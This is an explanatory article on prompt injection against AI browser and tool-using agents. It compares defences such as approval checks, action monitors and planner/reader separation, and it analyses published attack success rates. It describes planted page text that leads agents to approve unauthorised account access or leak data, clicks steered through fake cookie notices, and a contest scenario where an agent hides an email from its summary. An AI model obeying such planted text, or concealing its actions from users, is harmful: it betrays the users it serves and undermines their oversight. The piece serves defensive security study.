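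Limiting an agent to a short list of permitted sites works better for some tasks than others. A user reordering printer ink can name the shop in advance, but one who asks for the best headphones under $100 wants the agent to look in places they haven't thought of, which the list would limit.

*Limits on outgoing requests* are meant to keep stolen data from leaving. Meta, for example, bans addresses composed by the agent, because an agent could put a stolen code into the address of a page on the attacker's server and open it. A filter that checks only the domain is weaker, because data can also leave through a site the user wants the agent to visit. Comet's agent posted the stolen code as a reply on Reddit, the site the user had asked about, so the filter would have had to block replies too. On a shopping site, an agent could leak data in a message to the seller.

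### Who presses the approval button?

When an errand needs all three kinds of access, most designs ask the user for permission. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that users often miss or ignore warnings, and that frequent permission requests tire them and make their behaviour less secure. Meta lists "a user blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail.

Developers can reduce this habituation by asking less often and showing more. If a request appears before every click, users soon dismiss it without checking. A single request before payment that lists the product, seller, total and delivery address gives them something to check. The browser should take those details from the checkout page rather than from the agent, since a hijacked agent can describe the purchase falsely.

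The location of an approval button also matters, because a browser agent can press a button on a web page even when the service assumes that a person will. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, studied pages where a service asks its user to approve another company's access to their account. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a two-sentence note on that page presented the access request as part of the work. In another, the user asked the agent to finish a setup task, and the note gave an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

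Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs with the attack, and in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced it. Hossen then told Haiku that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 had succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the parties more openly. A developer who had tested only that version would have thought the instruction worked well.

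The remedy that worked was a check at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a record of exactly what the user's task authorises, such as access for one named company to one named account. It rejects any request that doesn't match. The agents were fooled as often as before and sent the request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected it every time. The service accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

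This was a test site with no login or second confirmation, and real services don't yet receive such a record. A shopping request would also be harder to write down in advance. "A pair under $100" sets a maximum price but doesn't name the product or seller, so a shop could enforce the limit and still accept an order for the wrong headphones. If nobody has recorded an approval in advance, the confirmation should appear where the agent can't click it, such as on the user's phone.

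### Checking each action

Some systems have a second model review each action before the browser carries it out. If that model reads the same pages as the agent, the same planted text may fool both. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to AgentSentinel, an earlier monitor that combined fixed rules with a language-model auditor.

Nikolić and colleagues describe how Google isolates Chrome's reviewing model from web content so that comments can't persuade it. But a reviewer with little information about the page may not be able to tell what a click will do. Payments and emails are easier to review because the amount or the recipient is part of the action.

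Action checkers also block some legitimate actions and allow some harmful ones, and few public figures on them exist. In a small test, *CT0* (2026), a project on AI models for cybersecurity, reports that an unguarded agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in 16 of 64 attacked runs. One guard model reduced the successful attacks to 4 but also cut the completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The test used only two fixed kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how well either guard would work against an attacker who adapts.

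### Planning before reading

A more thorough approach is to keep strangers' text away from the model that chooses the actions. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this into a complete system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works.

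Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague.

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The privileged model never sees the notes.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary.
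4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Before it sends the email, it checks that record against a policy, which might forbid sending private text to anyone outside the company.

If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may obey it and write a false summary. But it can't forward the user's passwords, because the program has no step that does so. Security engineers call this guarantee *control-flow integrity*. Content can change the values the program handles and influence which of its prepared branches it takes, but it can't add a new action.

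The program has to handle results that its author has never seen, so agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of agents with and without CaMeL running on each agent. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners seem to lose less performance under CaMeL.

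The same study found a gap in the guarantee. In one test, the user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent didn't obey the instruction, but it included it with the summary in a request to a second agent that sent messages. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The data leaked even though each agent followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which lowered performance by a further 3.2 points on average.

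### Bringing the separation to web pages

Web pages make advance planning harder. An email tool's function is known in advance, but a browser agent normally has to look at the page to find the button. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write out beforehand how to respond to everything the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner or a missing button. Their plans averaged about 40 branches and 213 lines of code, compared with about 4 branches and 52 lines for CaMeL on simpler office tasks. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the questions written into the plan.

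The paper reports that this design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure makes the design look better than it is because it counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the design completed 31 (28%) of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it.

The program also depends on the quarantined model to identify where to click. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent was still following its plan when it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering. Their extra checks, which compared the screenshot with the page's code or queried another model, didn't reliably prevent it.

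Nikolić and colleagues labelled strangers' content on web pages for a system called Untrusted Content Masking, which covers that content with placeholders such as "user comment" and lets the agent see the rest of the page. When the agent needs information from the hidden content, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date, or one item from a fixed list. A planted instruction doesn't fit any of these types. Some questions need a text answer, such as what new feature a user is requesting, and a person has to approve that text before the agent reads it.

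Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), again plans the whole task in advance but gives the planner better tools. Its developers wrote an interface for each of four test websites, with documented commands such as "search products". The planner writes and tests a program using these commands before anything runs on the live site. If the program fails, the planner may revise it up to three times, but it receives only error messages that contain no text from the site.

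| Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in groups of agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | 21.6 points fewer on average | Tool descriptions must say what each tool returns |
| CaMeL for computer use (Foerster and colleagues) | Planted text can't add actions, but fake notices can steer clicks | 28% of the tasks the unprotected agent managed, or 57% with five attempts | 1.88 times as much text to process |
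| Untrusted Content Masking (Nikolić and colleagues) | None | About the same as without it | 1.05 to 1.84 times the price |
| Baya (Chow and colleagues) | None, compared with 16.2% | 77.8%, compared with 66.7% | Nearly four times as slow, and a hand-built interface for each site |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The two results for CaMeL in groups also come from separate benchmarks. Baya's rates compare it with an ordinary agent that had the same interfaces and guidance, so its higher completion rate is surprising. On those four sites, planning in advance improved both the agent's work and its security.

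Baya's main drawback is the preparation it requires. The test forum's programming interface covered only a third of the forum tasks, so the researchers had to build the remaining commands by hand. An AI system could explore new websites and write the interfaces itself, but Chow and colleagues warn that planted text might influence commands that the planner later trusts.

Designs of this kind can't carry out a request such as "do whatever my boss's email says", because the actions have to come from the email's content. Chow and colleagues took their tasks from the WebArena benchmark, and an earlier analysis they cite found no such requests there. But WebArena's tasks are self-contained, and people may give their assistants vaguer ones.

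### The headphones errand, divided in two

Suppose the user names three shops and asks for the best-rated headphones under $100. A planner that has seen only this request writes a program to carry it out. A reader, which has no tools and no access to the user's accounts, examines each listing and its reviews. It may return only a name, a price and a rating from 1.0 to 5.0. The program is the actor. It has access to the shops and the user's card, but it never passes review text to a model that can choose actions.

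The reader returns three results:

| Listing | Price | Rating from the reader | True rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | $89 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Pair B | $79 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Pair C | $95 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

A review of pair C contains a planted instruction, and the reader obeys it. The program discards anything over $100, picks the highest-rated pair, which is C, and puts it in the cart. It fills in the address from the user's settings, checks the total at the checkout, and asks the user to confirm.

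The attacker has sold a bad pair of headphones, but can't do much else. The reader can't open the user's mailbox, follow a link to another shop or change the delivery address, because it has no tools and the program has no steps for these things. It can't reveal the card number because it is never given it. If it reports a price of $95 for a pair that costs $180, the program detects the mismatch at checkout, provided that it reads the total from a part of the page that the shop controls.

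*L3M* (2026), which describes a similar reader for software bug reports, measures this kind of influence in bits. Its reader must choose one of three answers, so a hostile page can pass on at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, per answer. A rating in steps of 0.1 allows 41 answers, or about 5.4 bits. A hostile page could still cause a pair of headphones to get a false rating, but 5.4 bits is far too little to spell out an instruction.

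The product's name is a weak point because it is free text, and a seller could put a whole sentence in it. The program can store the name and show it to the user, but no model that chooses actions should read it. It would be safer for the reader to return a number from the shop's product list.

The division also limits the user's options. If a forum thread recommends a fourth shop, the agent can't go there without permission, because the address would come from a stranger. This blocks the scam link to the $59 headphones, but also an honest recommendation for a small shop.

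### What a hijacked reader can still do

None of these designs rules out false values. Chow and colleagues explicitly exclude them from Baya's guarantee, giving the example of a seller who tricks an agent into buying a counterfeit. CaMeL's policies can stop a suspicious value from reaching a payment or an email, but a false product rating of 4.9 doesn't look suspicious.

Developers can limit how much one review distorts the result. Suppose pair C has forty reviews, and the 39 honest ones average 2.8 stars. If the quarantined model reads all forty together, a single planted instruction can make it return 4.9. Nikolić and colleagues instead have the model read each piece of content separately, with no memory of the others. The hostile review can then raise only its own score, at most to 5, which brings the average to (39 × 2.8 + 5) / 40, or about 2.86. This takes forty calls to the model instead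 of one, and a seller can still raise the average without hijacking the model by buying thirty false reviews.

Separate reading is less useful when the agent must find one particular item. If the user wants a specific model of headphones, a single listing can make the reader answer "yes, this is the one". Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. In the example with pair C, the confirmation request would still show the user a real shop, the correct total and their own address. The user could discover the false rating only if the request also linked to the reviews and they read them.

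## How is robustness tested, and what do the latest scores mean?

Developers test an agent's resistance to planted instructions by giving it ordinary tasks, putting attacks where it will read them, and counting how often the attacks work. Attack success rates published for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 between July and September 2026 range from 0% to 91%, depending on the attacker, the safeguards and the kind of task, so a rate means little without the conditions of the test.

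### What a sound test records

Suppose a tester plants a comment in the headphones thread that is meant to make the agent send the user's home address to a stranger. For each run, the tester needs to record:

- the user's task, which here is to buy headphones for under $100
- the attacker's goal, stated precisely enough for a program to check, such as a message with the address arriving in the tester's account
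- how far the agent went towards that goal, since an agent that opens the message form and then stops has followed the attacker partway but leaked nothing
- utility, meaning whether the agent still bought suitable headphones, both with the comment on the page and without it
- the number of attempts, and whether the tester revised the comment after each failure

If a test doesn't also measure how well an agent completes its tasks, an agent that refuses to open any page with comments would get a perfect robustness score. Whether partly successful attacks count as successes matters just as much. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 looked far worse when an attack only had to achieve part of its goal to count than when it had to achieve the whole goal.

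The same results can also give very different success rates, depending on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios. Suppose the tester makes 20 attempts in each of 10 scenarios, and 20 of the 200 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 10%, but the tester has broken 10% of the scenarios if all 20 successes came in one scenario, and 100% if there were two in each.

Press reports often don't distinguish the chance that any given attack works from the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts works. VentureBeat described tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, in which the agent operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt "the breach rate hits 78.6%". The 78.6% is almost certainly a share of scenarios, because Anthropic's later tests of this kind have 14 scenarios, and 11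 out of 14 is 78.6%.

### Older benchmarks and a search for new attacks

AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that He and colleagues used, dates from 2024. WASP followed in 2025 and runs its tests in a browser, on working imitations of real websites. Both helped make attacks on agents measurable, but they are now mainly of historical interest because their standard attacks don't change and good scores have become common. Even Villa and Tan's undefended agent failed only one WASP test in 42.

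Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) object in *MUZZLE* that WASP depends on a person to choose the page, the spot on the page and the wording of each attack, so it covers only the attacks that person thought of. WASP's imitation sites also don't connect with one another, so they can't reproduce an attack like Brave's on Comet, which began on Reddit and continued in Gmail.

MUZZLE, published in February 2026 by researchers at Northeastern University and Mozilla, automatically searches for attacks against agents using connected imitation sites, including a forum and a classified-ads site. It plants attacks using only actions open to an ordinary visitor, such as posting a comment, editing a profile or sending a message. It then reruns the user's whole task to check whether the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

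The search found 44 new attacks on four web applications, covering ten attacker goals and agents built on three models. Three attacks crossed from one application into another, and one was a phishing scenario tailored to agents. Because 44 is a count of distinct attacks, not a rate, it can't be compared with WASP's one in 42. The result shows that a hand-written set missed some attacks, but not how often a commenter would happen to find one.

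### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a system

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on some earlier model, and developers can tune a defence until those attacks fail. But a real attacker can study the finished defence and write new attacks against it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were designed to stop planted instructions, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

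Two of the twelve defences are familiar from earlier work, spotlighting and repeating the user's request after the outside content. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an online contest with over 500 participants, people produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on the repeated request. Repeating the request had roughly halved the success of fixed attacks in tests by He and colleagues, but it now looks like that protection only works against careless attackers.

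The attackers in these tests had unlimited computing power and could sometimes see inside the model, advantages that a stranger on a forum wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and say it was deliberate, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, since a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. That is the right standard for a developer who claims to prevent an attack, but it doesn't measure how likely a user's agent is to be hijacked in a given week.

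### A contest with 464 attackers

A public competition comes somewhat closer to answering that question because its attackers are people with limited time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with software tools, 15 involved coding, and eight had the agent work through a screen. The planted text appeared where an outsider might plausibly write, including review fields and advertisements.

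To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, it also had to leave no trace in the agent's final message. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and omits it from an otherwise ordinary-looking summary. Saxton's agents, by contrast, reported the suspicious text they found, but a user who relies on such reports would not find out about a concealed attack.

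The participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates per attempt, which ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model resisted every attack. Certain strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker may not need to know which model will read the page.

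Participants also kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout the contest, which suggests that they had not run out of ideas when it ended.

Unlike a commenter, the participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. But a better attacker could exceed these rates under the same rules, because the results depend on the skill of the people who took part, and a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on them. Dziemian and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the participants' advantages to call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

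### The July 2026 scores

Gray Swan has since turned such contests into a benchmark. The version from early 2026 has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. These attacks are separate from the 2,679 that Dziemian and colleagues collected from the original 41 scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, gives test scores for one attempt and for up to fifteen. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

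| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Among models from other companies, Meta's Muse Spark did best, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within fifteen attempts. The rates for the GPT-5.6 variants Terra and Luna were 30.4% and 43.9%. Attackers succeeded more often with a single try against Sol than with fifteen tries against Opus 5.

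Anthropic ran this comparison of its own models with its rivals'. It tested Claude without additional safeguards, but tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards could only have helped the rivals. There may also be a bias in Claude's favor, but it is harder to check. After the original contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks used against its models to help make them more robust. A developer that trained on those attacks would probably do better on later ones of the same kind.

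If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifteen succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>. For Sol, with *p* = 0.031, this gives 37.6%. The measured figure is 20.0%, so the successes must be concentrated in fewer sets of fifteen attempts than the formula predicts.

An invented example gives almost the same two numbers. Suppose each attempt has a 14% chance of success in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The overall success rate for one attempt is 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1%. After fifteen attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or just under 20% of the total. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but the average is a poor guide to a user's risk on a given task, because some tasks carry much more risk than 3.1% and many carry almost none.

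The formula gives 3.0% for Opus 5, but the measured value is 2.0%. This gap is weak evidence because the published 0.2% is rounded, and the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%.

### What the browser test measured

Gray Swan's scenarios cover coding, software tools and screen use, but none is specifically about a web browser. Anthropic therefore has its own browser test.

The July version has 129 scenarios that Anthropic kept out of training. The agent always sees the attack, the attacker gets ten attempts per scenario, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. Anthropic ran the test once on the model alone and once with what it calls auto mode, in which a probe inspects incoming content and a second filter blocks dangerous actions. In September it published a new round with 110 scenarios. The table gives the results for models that could reason before acting.

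| Round and model | Successful attempts, bare model | Scenarios broken, bare model | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| July, Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July, Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| September, Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| September, Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
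| September, Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| September, Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Successful attacks were more clearly clustered in the July results for Opus 5, where about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 40 scenarios. They occurred in only 11, and more than four in ten attempts in those scenarios succeeded.

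More capable models are not necessarily safer. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, yet attacks succeeded against it in nearly eight times as many scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak link between capability and robustness.

The zero scores are due more to auto mode than to any model. Opus 4.8 failed in most scenarios without protection, but with auto mode it let through one of 1,290 attempts. The table doesn't report utility, so it doesn't show how many legitimate clicks auto mode blocks. Blocking can prevent an agent from completing some ordinary tasks, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test.

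The test also covered only 129 scenarios. Even with zero failures, an attacker might still be able to break up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence, if the 129 were a random sample of all possible attacks. That limit may not hold, because testers wrote the attacks and Anthropic selected the scenarios.

### Six weeks later

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how quickly these scores go out of date. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and several hundred attacks to its benchmark, bringing it to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and this time it ran the tests itself. Opus 5's rate of successful attacks within fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%, and the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2%. Most of the other models fell between 24% and 53%.

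Fable 5.1 failed most often when it worked through a screen. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of those cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases with software tools. The best score is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

Scores listed for Fable 5.1 partly reflect the work of an older model, because Anthropic's system passes a request to that model when a filter detects content related to hacking or biological weapons. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs in this benchmark. In a separate coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the score in that test fairly reflects what a customer would get but reveals very little about Fable 5.1 itself.

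That coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade trains on 40 scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each of the same 40. In September, Gray Swan also tried a stronger version that had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Opus 5's results, again with reasoning switched on, were as follows:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
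|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, earlier attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The rise between the first two rows probably comes from the older model, which answered 57% of requests sent to Opus 5 in September. The jump in the last row comes from the attacker, which sometimes succeeded against the older model but also beat Opus 5. Nine in ten attacks on Opus 5 later succeeded on the same kind of test, as Nasr and colleagues would have predicted, although anyone reading the card in July could have concluded that the model was almost immune to planted instructions in code.

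Anthropic treats the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because a real attacker can't practise on the exact scenario hundreds of times. That is reasonable, although an attacker who subscribes to the same product can practise on a copy of a forum page. The probes cut the success rate substantially, to 18%, but an attacker with 200 attempts still broke every scenario.

This stronger version did not succeed on any of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This does not prove that the new model resists it, because the filter determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered and may have sent the most dangerous ones elsewhere.

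The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan found that some earlier Claude 5 results labelled "without thinking" came from runs in which the models could reason first. With reasoning turned off, Opus 5's rate in the screen-use test is 3.57%, not the 0.39% reported in July's card.

Scores from other developers are harder to compare. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. The remaining 2.87% of indirect injections can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, because the two numbers come from different tests. A fair comparison would need the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards.

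These scores also don't describe the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, six days after *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card for Fable 5.1's successor. That card has a section on prompt injection, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Someone choosing between products should look in those sections for current figures, and check whether each percentage refers to attempts or scenarios before comparing them.

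### Is the problem solved for browsers?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the most optimistic reading of the July results, based on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios and the drop from 5.5% to 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The article also mentions that the zero depends on auto mode and that Sonnet 5 does better than Opus 5 without it, so if the problem has been solved, the solution is in the software around the model.

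OpenAI, however, expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, considers it unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists.

To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. Parameterised queries solved SQL injection in the sense that a programmer who uses them can rule the attack out. An attack success rate, however low, can't provide that assurance, because it shows only that certain attackers failed. The Decoder asks whether attacks on one product still work often enough to worry about, and the evidence on that narrower question is much better than it was a year ago. Few attackers will be as capable as the professionals who wrote the attacks in Anthropic's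 browser test, and most of the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web was crude and copied.

The evidence still doesn't justify "solved", even in the narrower sense. Anthropic developed the September browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then ran them on newer models, so the results show only that those models, with auto mode, resist attacks aimed at an older one. An attacker who studied the current model and auto mode together might do better, and the coding results suggest how much better. Those tests used code rather than web pages, so the 91% can't be applied to browsers. But nobody has given a reason why a browser agent would be immune to the same effort, and the danger is at least as great, because the agent may be logged in to a bank or mailbox.

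In February, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. By July, the earlier version of Shade was succeeding in 7.03% of its attempts on Opus 4.8, a later model, and had broken 23 of 40 scenarios. The attacker may have improved, the scenarios may have become harder, or the later model may be weaker. In any of these cases, the February result was a poor guide for customers to the next few months.

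Anthropic's browser results used to be received more cautiously. When an earlier version of the Chrome extension reached an attack success rate of about 1%, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described this as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". Going from 1% to zero in a test of 129 scenarios is the same kind of progress and should be treated with the same caution.

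### One comment, many readers

A low attack success rate per attempt is less reassuring when the attacker can reach many agents. A single comment in a popular thread creates a new attempt every time an agent reads it. If 10,000 agents read it and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying, the attacker would hijack 20 on average.

That average could be misleading because the attempts would not be independent. The agents would read the same words, and many would run on the same model. A comment that fails on the first agent will probably fail on nearly all of them, while one that works may work on thousands before the developer notices. Each new comment therefore gives the attacker another small chance of a large success. The benchmark also tested agents without special safeguards, using attacks already known to be effective, so 0.2% would be too high for an ordinary comment on a protected product.

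### Attacks that the scores leave out

In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, each scenario had one passage planted near the end of a conversation prepared in advance, and the agent then had a single turn to act. This is a reasonable test of an agent that opens one malicious email, but a poor test of one that scrolls through a feed for half an hour. Usman found that the selection of posts in a feed can change a weaker model's decision even when no single post is an attack. The browser scenarios don't test for this either, because each one is built around an attack that the agent is certain to see.

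Injection benchmarks also leave out scams, since a fake shop need not contain any instructions for AI. An agent that resists injections may still fall for scams, and vice versa. GPT-5.6 Luna was the least robust of the three GPT-5.6 variants on Gray Swan's July benchmark, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within fifteen attempts. Yet it fell for fewer scams than any other model in Wu and colleagues' test, at 11%. The two tests compared it with different models, but a shopper who picked an agent by its injection score alone could easily end up with one that pays fake shops.

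Manipulation without instructions is even harder to score. Suppose thirty bought reviews lead the agent to order the mediocre headphones for $89. The agent has followed the user's request, stayed within the budget and sent no data to anyone. A typical test would record a completed task and no successful attack, so the manipulated purchase would raise the agent's utility score. To catch the manipulation, the tester would have to decide beforehand which pair honest reviews would support and count any other purchase as a failure.
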